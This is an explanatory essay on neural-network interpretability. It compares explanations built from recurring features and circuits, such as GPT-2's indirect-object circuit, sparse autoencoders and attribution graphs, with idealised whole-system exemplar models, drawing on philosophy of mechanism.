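# What explains a neural network's behaviour: recurring features and circuits, or idealised models of whole systems

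## What is being explained, and by what kind of unit

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, not a programmer, so engineers can read every one and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain why, and they follow two broad strategies. One is to look inside the network for small causal parts that do the same job across different inputs, and perhaps across different networks. The other is to study a simplified model of a whole system and apply its lessons to real networks, noting where the two differ.

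GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They tested the model on over 100,000 sentences of this form, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their explanation of this behaviour is a list of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another. Together, these heads detect the repeated name and steer the output towards the other one.

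In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a tiny network from scratch instead of analysing GPT-2. The network learned a stripped-down version of the task, with six names, two marker symbols and no other words. Two attention heads in a single layer were enough for perfect accuracy. The training data contained all 60 sequences that the task allows, so this accuracy is not evidence of how the network would handle new sentences. But the mechanism is easy to understand, and Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be needlessly complicated because those models had to learn so many tasks at once. The tiny network would then serve as an exemplar, a simple case that stands for a wider class.

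The contrast between these two answers is a way of ordering the literature, but it does not divide researchers into two schools. Adhikari, for example, analyses the tiny network one attention head at a time, with the same tools researchers use on GPT-2, and builds on earlier work on single-layer models by Buck Shlegeris, who is also one of Wang's co-authors.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain this design plainly in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

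An attention head determines which tokens to take information from and, separately, what information to move from them. It compares a "query" vector computed at one token with "key" vectors computed at that token and the ones before it, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match more closely. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with high weight. The head then adds up "value" vectors from those tokens, in proportion to their weights, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. It uses many simple units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a non-linear function.

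Heads and MLP layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If x is the stream as it enters a layer of GPT-2 small, then after the attention heads have done their work it is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

where each h is the output of one head, and the MLP layer adds its own output on top. The intermediate values that the network computes on a given input are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer the network converts the stream at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

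The additions let a researcher split a logit into contributions from separate parts. In Adhikari's two-head network, one head writes roughly the sum of the two names, which raises both logits by some amount a. The other writes roughly the difference between them, which raises the right name's logit by b and lowers the wrong name's by b. The right name ends with a + b and the wrong one with a − b, so if a and b are about equal, the two contributions to the wrong name's logit roughly cancel. This description is approximate, because the second head's output also lies partly along the sum. A network with a single head gave each name a probability of about one half.

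Researchers usually measure performance on the name task by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

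### Removing parts and swapping activations

Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what changes. The crudest version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average value of their inputs, so they instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

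Activation patching is more selective. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and looks at the effect on the output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through a case with two prompts that differ in one word:

1. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary".
2. In the corrupted prompt "Mary gave the bag" replaces "John gave the bag", and the right answer becomes "John".
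3. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores all the activations.
4. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its stored clean value, lets the network finish, and reads off the logit difference.

Nanda puts the logit difference in this example at about 3. Suppose that the corrupted run gives −3 and the patched run gives +1.8 (both figures are invented for illustration). The share of the behaviour that the patch has restored is then

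(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.8.

If patching one activation out of many thousands moved the output 80% of the way from "John" to "Mary", that would be strong evidence that the activation matters. Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position of GPT-2 small and found that the decisive information was at the second mention of the subject in the early layers, then moved directly to the final token at around layers 7 and 8.

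Patching activations in only one direction between a clean and a corrupted run can miss part of a circuit. Clean-to-corrupted patching tests whether an activation suffices to restore a behaviour, while corrupted-to-clean patching tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a part C that produces the answer only if two earlier parts, A and B, both supply the right signal. Copying a clean A into the corrupted run does not restore the answer, since B is still wrong, but copying a corrupted A into the clean run destroys it. If C needs only one of the two signals, copying a clean A restores the answer and copying a corrupted A does no harm.

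Real networks contain arrangements of both types. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after an ablation has disabled the heads that normally do so. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70% from other work, so the disabled part still has a visible effect but looks much less important than it was. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that patching results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted and how success is measured.

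### Three kinds of variation

The context of a behaviour is whatever varies while the behaviour stays nominally the same: the wording, the position of a word, the language, the task, the training run, or the model. An explanation that is right in one context can easily fail in another, as the patching experiment on John and Mary shows.

In both of Nanda's prompts the first clause reads "When John and Mary went to the store". One part of the network might carry "the answer is Mary" and another "the answer is the second name". Copying either from the clean run into the corrupted run gives "Mary", so the experiment does not distinguish them. If the clean activation instead comes from a sentence that opens "When Mary and John", the part that carries the name still produces "Mary", but the part that carries the position now points to the first name, which in the corrupted sentence is John. Someone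 who had tested only the original pair could label the positional part a carrier of names, and that explanation would fit the original data but fail on the new prompt.

A patching experiment also doesn't reveal how a network handles what its two prompts have in common. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them reveals the parts of the network that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts that make the answer a country. They conclude that patching supports claims only about the range of prompts that the researcher tested.

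Anyone with access to a model can study variation across prompts by running more inputs, because the weights stay the same. Variation across training runs is harder to study because it requires a second network. Training typically starts from random weights, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, so two runs with the same design and data can end with different weights. Even equally accurate networks may work differently, because there are often many possible algorithms for a given task. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe this multiplicity of algorithms as a common motive for looking inside networks.

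Model families differ in architecture, size and training data, and even small design changes can alter the solution a network learns. Adhikari's two heads split the work into a sum and a difference when they were in the same layer. In a network with one head in each of two layers, the later head built on the output of the earlier one, mainly through its queries and keys. When Adhikari retrained the one-layer network without word-position information, its two heads came to behave alike and accuracy fell to about 70%.

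These kinds of variation are independent. A circuit could work the same way on every prompt in GPT-2 small and still be absent from a retrained copy. A simplified model could describe a strategy that many networks share but be wrong about the details of each one.

### Mechanisms and their stability

Philosophers of science have a developed account of explaining something by its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. In GPT-2 small, the parts are heads, their activities are attending and copying, and their organisation is the order in which they read one another's output. Which parts count depends on the phenomenon being explained. Wang and colleagues built their sentences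 from 15 templates, and a mechanism for completing those templates need not be a mechanism for avoiding repeated names in all English text.

Explaining a network's behaviour requires showing what depends on what, and even a complete description may not do this. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a language model in full as a single mathematical function and learn nothing about why it behaves as it does in a given case. They take their account of dependence from interventionism, a theory of causation associated mainly with the philosopher James Woodward, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Ablation and patching are interventions in this sense.

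Woodward's 2002 definition of a mechanism requires that each part obey a generalisation that continues to hold under interventions, and that one can change the generalisation for one part without changing those for the others. He also holds that a causal relation is more stable the wider the range of background conditions over which it holds, and that, other things being equal, a more stable relation explains more. By this standard, a head that copies names in all kinds of text explains more than one that copies them in 15 templates. Stuart Glennan, another philosopher of mechanisms, also requires that one could in principle remove a part and study its properties in another context. The encyclopedia suggests this may be too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms.

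The backup heads show that calling a part stable is ambiguous. Ablating their neighbours does not change their weights, so the rule by which each backup head turns input into output may be stable even though its role, the contribution it makes to the answer, is not. Some researchers hold that a part has a role only relative to a context.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic" in research on neural networks. The strictest covers only claims about causal mechanisms, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two refer to a particular research community and to interpretability research as a whole. The strict use is the relevant one for questions about stability.

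### Levels, scope and the choice of parts

Explanations can take forms other than descriptions of small parts or simplified models of whole systems. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The paper applies these axes to research on in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and on grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

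Two of these axes are easy to confuse. Level of organisation concerns the size of the units in an explanation, and scope of generalisation concerns how many cases it covers. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in GPT-2 small at the level of heads, and they established their account for one model and one family of sentences. But an explanation with small units can still have wide scope. If heads of the same type appeared in every language model, an explanation in terms of heads would be very general. A model of a whole system does not generalise just because it is simple, since somebody has to show that real networks resemble it in the relevant respect.

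Whether two networks "do the same thing" also depends on the level of analysis. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) borrows three levels from cognitive science: the function that shapes a system, the solution the system finds, and the realisation of that solution in weights and units. Adhikari's network and GPT-2 small both output the name that occurs only once, but they differ in how they do it.

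Williams and colleagues count the question of what a network's parts are among the field's open problems. The obvious candidates, such as neurons and attention heads, often have no single meaningful role, so researchers increasingly look for units that spread across many neurons. The most popular is the feature, a property that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. (Williams and colleagues complain that "feature" sometimes means the property and sometimes the direction.) To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. But the dictionary depends on the experimenter's settings, which can yield a few coarse features or many fine ones, and there is no principled way to choose between them.

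Many researchers regard this as a defect in the method because they assume there is a true set of features to find. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without supposing that only one of these divisions is real, and they choose among them according to what they want to know. Researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard allows many divisions, but one whose parts change their behaviour with every new prompt will do badly on all three counts.

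## The case for features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the case for small recurring parts as three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental units of a network, and they correspond to directions. A direction here is a linear combination of the neurons in one layer, and a single neuron is the simplest example.
2. The weights between features join them into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
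3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative. They compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong view was worth stating even at the risk of a similar error. They also meant the claims as advice on how to do research. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of an entire network's behaviour, and they proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and connections instead.

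"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" takes most of its examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Some neurons in one of its early layers respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they optimised an image to excite one of the neurons, the image filled with curves. Photographs that strongly excited the neuron contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. The neurons also responded to artificial curves, but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. The other three arguments are about connections. The weights leading into a neuron form a recognisable procedure for finding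 curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use its output, and a copy with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. Olah and colleagues admit that a neuron might still respond to something else in rare cases.

The weights illustrate the second claim. A curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights lie along an arc, so the later neuron responds most when the earlier ones detect a matching piece of curve at each point of the arc. Curves at the opposite angle inhibit it. A larger circuit detects dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over several layers and then merge into neurons that respond to both. The network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised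 that training had produced something so orderly.

They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, mainly that curve detectors and a few other simple features had turned up in several vision networks.

### What reuse would make possible

If a part of a network keeps its role, researchers need to work out that role only once and can then use it in new explanations. For example, someone who already understands curve detectors can build on that knowledge when studying the circle detectors that depend on them. Olah and colleagues imagined that, if universality held in its strongest form, there could be a "periodic table of visual features" that applied across models. They also hoped to catalogue motifs, which are patterns of connection such as the merging of two cases in the dog circuit. Understanding a motif would give researchers a head start on every circuit that contained it.

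Someone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do, and making the edit then tests the explanation. Olah and colleagues considered this the main scientific attraction of circuits, since true general statements about a whole network are very hard to make. Each statement about a circuit covers very little, however. They thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, but in 2020 this was a hope.

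The first two claims could still be true if universality fails, but researchers would save less work. They would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, hope that those models stop changing every year.

Vision networks are also a favourable case. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so by design a curve detector works the same way in the top left corner as in the bottom right. Researchers discovered that it also responds consistently across different photographs, which is a result of what the network learned. Language models have no close equivalent to this built-in repetition across an image, although a transformer does apply the same weights at every token.

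### From neurons to directions

The search for meaningful parts began with neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s went through the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Many other neurons have no single description. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not, since the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes in one case and to shiny bodywork in another. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, so nobody can read an algorithm from such weights.

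A circuit for cars suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. So the network had already separated cars from everything else before it mixed them with dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still recover which was there.

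A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. So the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, could in principle hold many more than 768 features, each interfering slightly with the rest. That real networks do this on a large scale is a hypothesis, and much of the support for it comes from small artificial networks built to show the effect.

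If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions rather than neurons. But a space has infinitely many directions, so they need a way to choose among them. The most popular method relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of a network's many features are active on any one input. Barez and colleagues point out that this idea came from research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, decades before it was applied to language models.

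### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a large sample of activations. For an activation vector x, a standard version works as follows:

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a strength, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The weights W_enc and biases b_enc are learned. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so an entry can be completely off.
2. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry.
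3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rewritten one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active entries. The experimenter chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long, without reducing the number of active entries.

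Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features, "dog", "car" and "boat". Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. A picture of a dog produces the activation x = (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals x. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

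Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also reproduce x exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But the loss would be higher, at 0.5, so training favours the description that uses only the dog direction.

If a picture contains both a dog and a car, each at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the encoder gives strengths of 1, 1 and 0. It finds the right two features but at half their proper strength, and the squared error is 1. Overlapping directions work well only for features that rarely occur together, the condition Olah and colleagues gave for cars and dogs.

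In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a one-layer transformer. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) uses their study as a test case. The transformer's MLP layer had 512 neurons. From its activations on 8 billion data points, the autoencoders extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human judge rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, and found the features much easier to interpret. The researchers also had one language model write a short description of each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons tested the same way.

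A readable dictionary might still be a poor guide to what the network uses, since the penalty favours tidy descriptions whether or not later layers respond to the same directions. Bricken and colleagues had some evidence that the model used these features, because its output changed predictably when they artificially activated particular ones. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Their survey also lists the method's faults, including duplicate entries and dictionaries that change when the autoencoder starts from different random weights.

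### The indirect-object circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues worked on GPT-2 small the year before Bricken's study. Their circuit is made of whole attention heads, so it is coarser than the circuits of Olah and colleagues, which are made of features. Wang's team believed their work was the largest attempt up to then to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It would be enough to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The circuit's 26 heads do something close to this, and Wang and colleagues sorted them into seven classes.

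| Class of heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | the first "John" | Records next to "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | the first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | the second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
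| S-inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | the final "to" | varies from head to head | Copies the right name if the name movers are disabled |

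Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, which restricts the effect of a changed activation to chosen routes instead of letting it affect everything that comes after, as ordinary activation patching does. They replaced each head's activation with the one from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the output without passing through any other head. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was contributing directly to the right answer.

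This test identified the name movers, which on average gave 59% of their attention to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified the S-inhibition heads. Disrupting these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more. The researchers traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in the output of those heads did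 at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name did less than 8% as much.

Wang and colleagues also found components that were not part of the simple procedure. Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences, but here their output points to an earlier word. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. The researchers discovered the backups when they ablated all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

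To score the circuit, they replaced every attention head outside it with its average output and ran the task again. The full model has an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that. Its faithfulness is therefore

(3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 = 0.87, or 87%.

The MLP layers stayed intact throughout. Ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so the score does not mean that 26 heads alone can do the task.

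A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while missing parts. If a model contains two separate circuits that each produce the right answer, a researcher who finds only one of them may measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. They performed similarly when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when the researchers searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, they found some where the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit but did worse on the easier completeness tests.

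Knowing the circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The researchers acknowledge that someone who didn't know the circuit could also have thought of such passages.

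In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used the same task to audit GPT-2 small with sparse features, partly because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, and partly because the features could be compared with the existing circuit. The model was right on 79.7% of prompts. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John", and the average probability of the right name in their data was just 49%.

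### Attribution graphs

An attention head that moves names in one sentence may do unrelated work in the next, and so may an MLP layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built their circuits from dictionary features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activation it is given, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and reproduces the layer's *output*, so it imitates a step of computation. The difference matters for circuits because an MLP layer is non-linear. With autoencoders on either side of the layer, a researcher would know which features went in and which came out, but not which input features produced which output features.

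Ameisen and colleagues let each feature write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, an arrangement they call a cross-layer transcoder. If a(1), a(2) and a(3) are the feature strengths in the first three layers, and D(1→3) is the decoder from layer 1 to layer 3, then the estimated MLP output at layer 3 is

ŷ(3) = D(1→3) a(1) + D(2→3) a(2) + D(3→3) a(3).

Training again minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, so training can't reduce it just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors. An ordinary autoencoder prevents this by fixing the vectors' lengths. The penalty also levels off as strengths rise, so a strong feature is penalised little more than a moderate one.

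A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of all its MLP layers. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This was a hard test, because it used only prompts where the original was right and at most 80% confident. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a weak basis for explaining it.

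Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected the model separately for each prompt. They kept the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, and at each layer and position they added back whatever the transcoder had missed. By construction, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but they acknowledge that the two could still work by different mechanisms.

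The attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the added corrections, or error nodes. An arrow from one feature to another has the value

A = (strength of the first feature) × (weight between the two),

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have no arrows coming in. They mark the places where the computation continues but the explanation stops.

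About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features into "supernodes". They do this by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

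### Tracing 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Ameisen and colleagues found that it computes this sum along parallel paths. One path handles only the final digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at around 92. Combined, the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

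The features for pairs of digits may seem an unnecessary step, but the network cannot detect a sum directly from its two parts. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4),

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 has positive inputs on the left, so at least one input on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, and could not be a pure detector of sums equal to 5. Something has to come in between, and in the graph this is the job of the pair features.

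Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, activity fell along the whole final-digit path, while the paths for size were mostly unaffected. The model then output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was unchanged, but the final digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By that logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but it gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The better evidence for the graph is that the two kinds of path could be disrupted separately, since suppressing the features for approximate size left the final-digit path unchanged.

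On the other prompts, interventions broadly agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attends to one token and not another. It would miss much of the indirect-object circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting attention.

A companion paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to many other behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that it found similar circuits when the model received the same prompt in three languages. Such reuse would make a catalogue of parts worthwhile. Anthropic has since made tools for producing these graphs freely available. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library behind them, which people can also use through the Neuronpedia website.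 In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat replacement models as an established way to find circuits, but remain unsure whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most for safety.

### Taking systems apart and putting them back together

Philosophers have defended this approach on general grounds. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook criticise explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, because its tools mostly answer narrow questions. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around one decision to show which parts of the input mattered most. Kästner and Crook argue that no number of such answers will reveal how a system works as a whole, and that people need to know this to anticipate what it will do in new situations.

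Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when a paper label reading "phone" was stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error, and highlighting the label as important would not have explained it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words. Knowing this makes it easy to understand the error and the likely effect of other labels on other objects.

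Kästner and Crook want to understand the whole system, and they expect to do so by studying its parts. They recommend three activities from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers have learned.

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 went through all three steps. The OpenAI team grouped the neurons of the early layers into families, traced the connections back to the input, and summarised a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. A team member then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow that summary, and the network's responses closely resembled those of the original. Recomposition is a demanding test, because a description that omitted something essential would be unlikely to produce a working copy. The working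 copy shows that the described algorithm can detect curves, and the similarity of its weights and responses to the original's suggests that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm.

Kästner and Crook answer several objections. They respond to the worry that large models have too many parameters by saying that researchers are looking for patterns, and that one pattern can account for many parameters and recur many times. Others doubt that people have the right concepts for what networks learn, but Kästner and Crook think scientists can invent new ones, as they always have. Some object that decades of such research have not explained the brain, but researchers can read every connection in an artificial network and repeat an experiment on it with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain. Kästner and Crook answer concerns about cost by saying they expect some findings about one language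 model to carry over to others, so part of their case depends on universality.

Rabiza defends the same three activities but is more cautious about how far they will reach. On strict accounts, a mechanistic explanation must include every relevant detail, down to the physical parts, but a neural network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza argues that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which leave out physical detail on purpose and are still good enough for most questions about what a network computes.

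The objection about scale is harder to answer. The curve circuit occupies the first five layers of a 22-layer network, and Bricken's transformer had one layer, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. Success in these cases does not show that larger systems can be divided into parts as neatly. Rabiza accepts that large networks may be close to non-decomposable, meaning that what each component does depends heavily on its interactions with many others. If so, better instruments would not help, because a component studied on its own would no longer do what it does in the network. For such systems, Rabiza recommends explanations that start from the overall pattern of connections instead of the parts.

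## The case for idealised exemplar models

A catalogue of components explains little if what each component does depends heavily on its interactions with many others. The alternative is to find a simplified system that a person can understand completely, then extend that understanding to similar systems, stating where they differ from it.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defends a similar view of brain research in her book *The Brain Abstracted*. Burnston (2024) sets out her reasons in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*. The brain has billions of neurons, no two exactly alike, and it changes continually, so neuroscientists cannot describe it literally. They study simplified versions of it, each organised around an analogy such as the computer. Chirimuuta thinks that recognising where an analogy fails helps neuroscience advance, and that new theories often start from the failures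 of old ones. She also criticises attempts to explain the whole brain by basic, unchanging components. Reflex theory, for example, tried to explain all behaviour as combinations of learned reflexes. Its critics objected that the simple reactions of the spinal cord are a poor guide to what a whole animal does.

Burnston admires Chirimuuta's book but denies that decomposing a system requires its parts to stay the same. He thinks a system can be more or less decomposable, and that its organisation can change with context. He also objects that Chirimuuta assumes deep networks are unintelligible, despite many attempts to find compact descriptions of them. Her argument is weaker for artificial networks than for brains, which are harder to inspect and never stop changing. It gives a reason to try simplified models of whole systems, but it does not prove that explanations by parts will fail.

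An exemplar can be either a small network or a simplified account of a large one. Researchers can give a complete and literally true account of a small network they train from scratch, like Adhikari's, but that account may not help explain larger networks. A simplified account of how a large network is organised as a whole describes the system they want to understand, but it may be wrong about that system.

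### Abstraction and idealisation

Every explanation leaves something out. Philosophers call this abstraction and distinguish it from idealisation, which means saying something false on purpose. An account of GPT-2 small that doesn't mention the MLP layers is abstract. The sum-and-difference account of Adhikari's two heads is idealised, because it treats a rough division of labour between them as exact.

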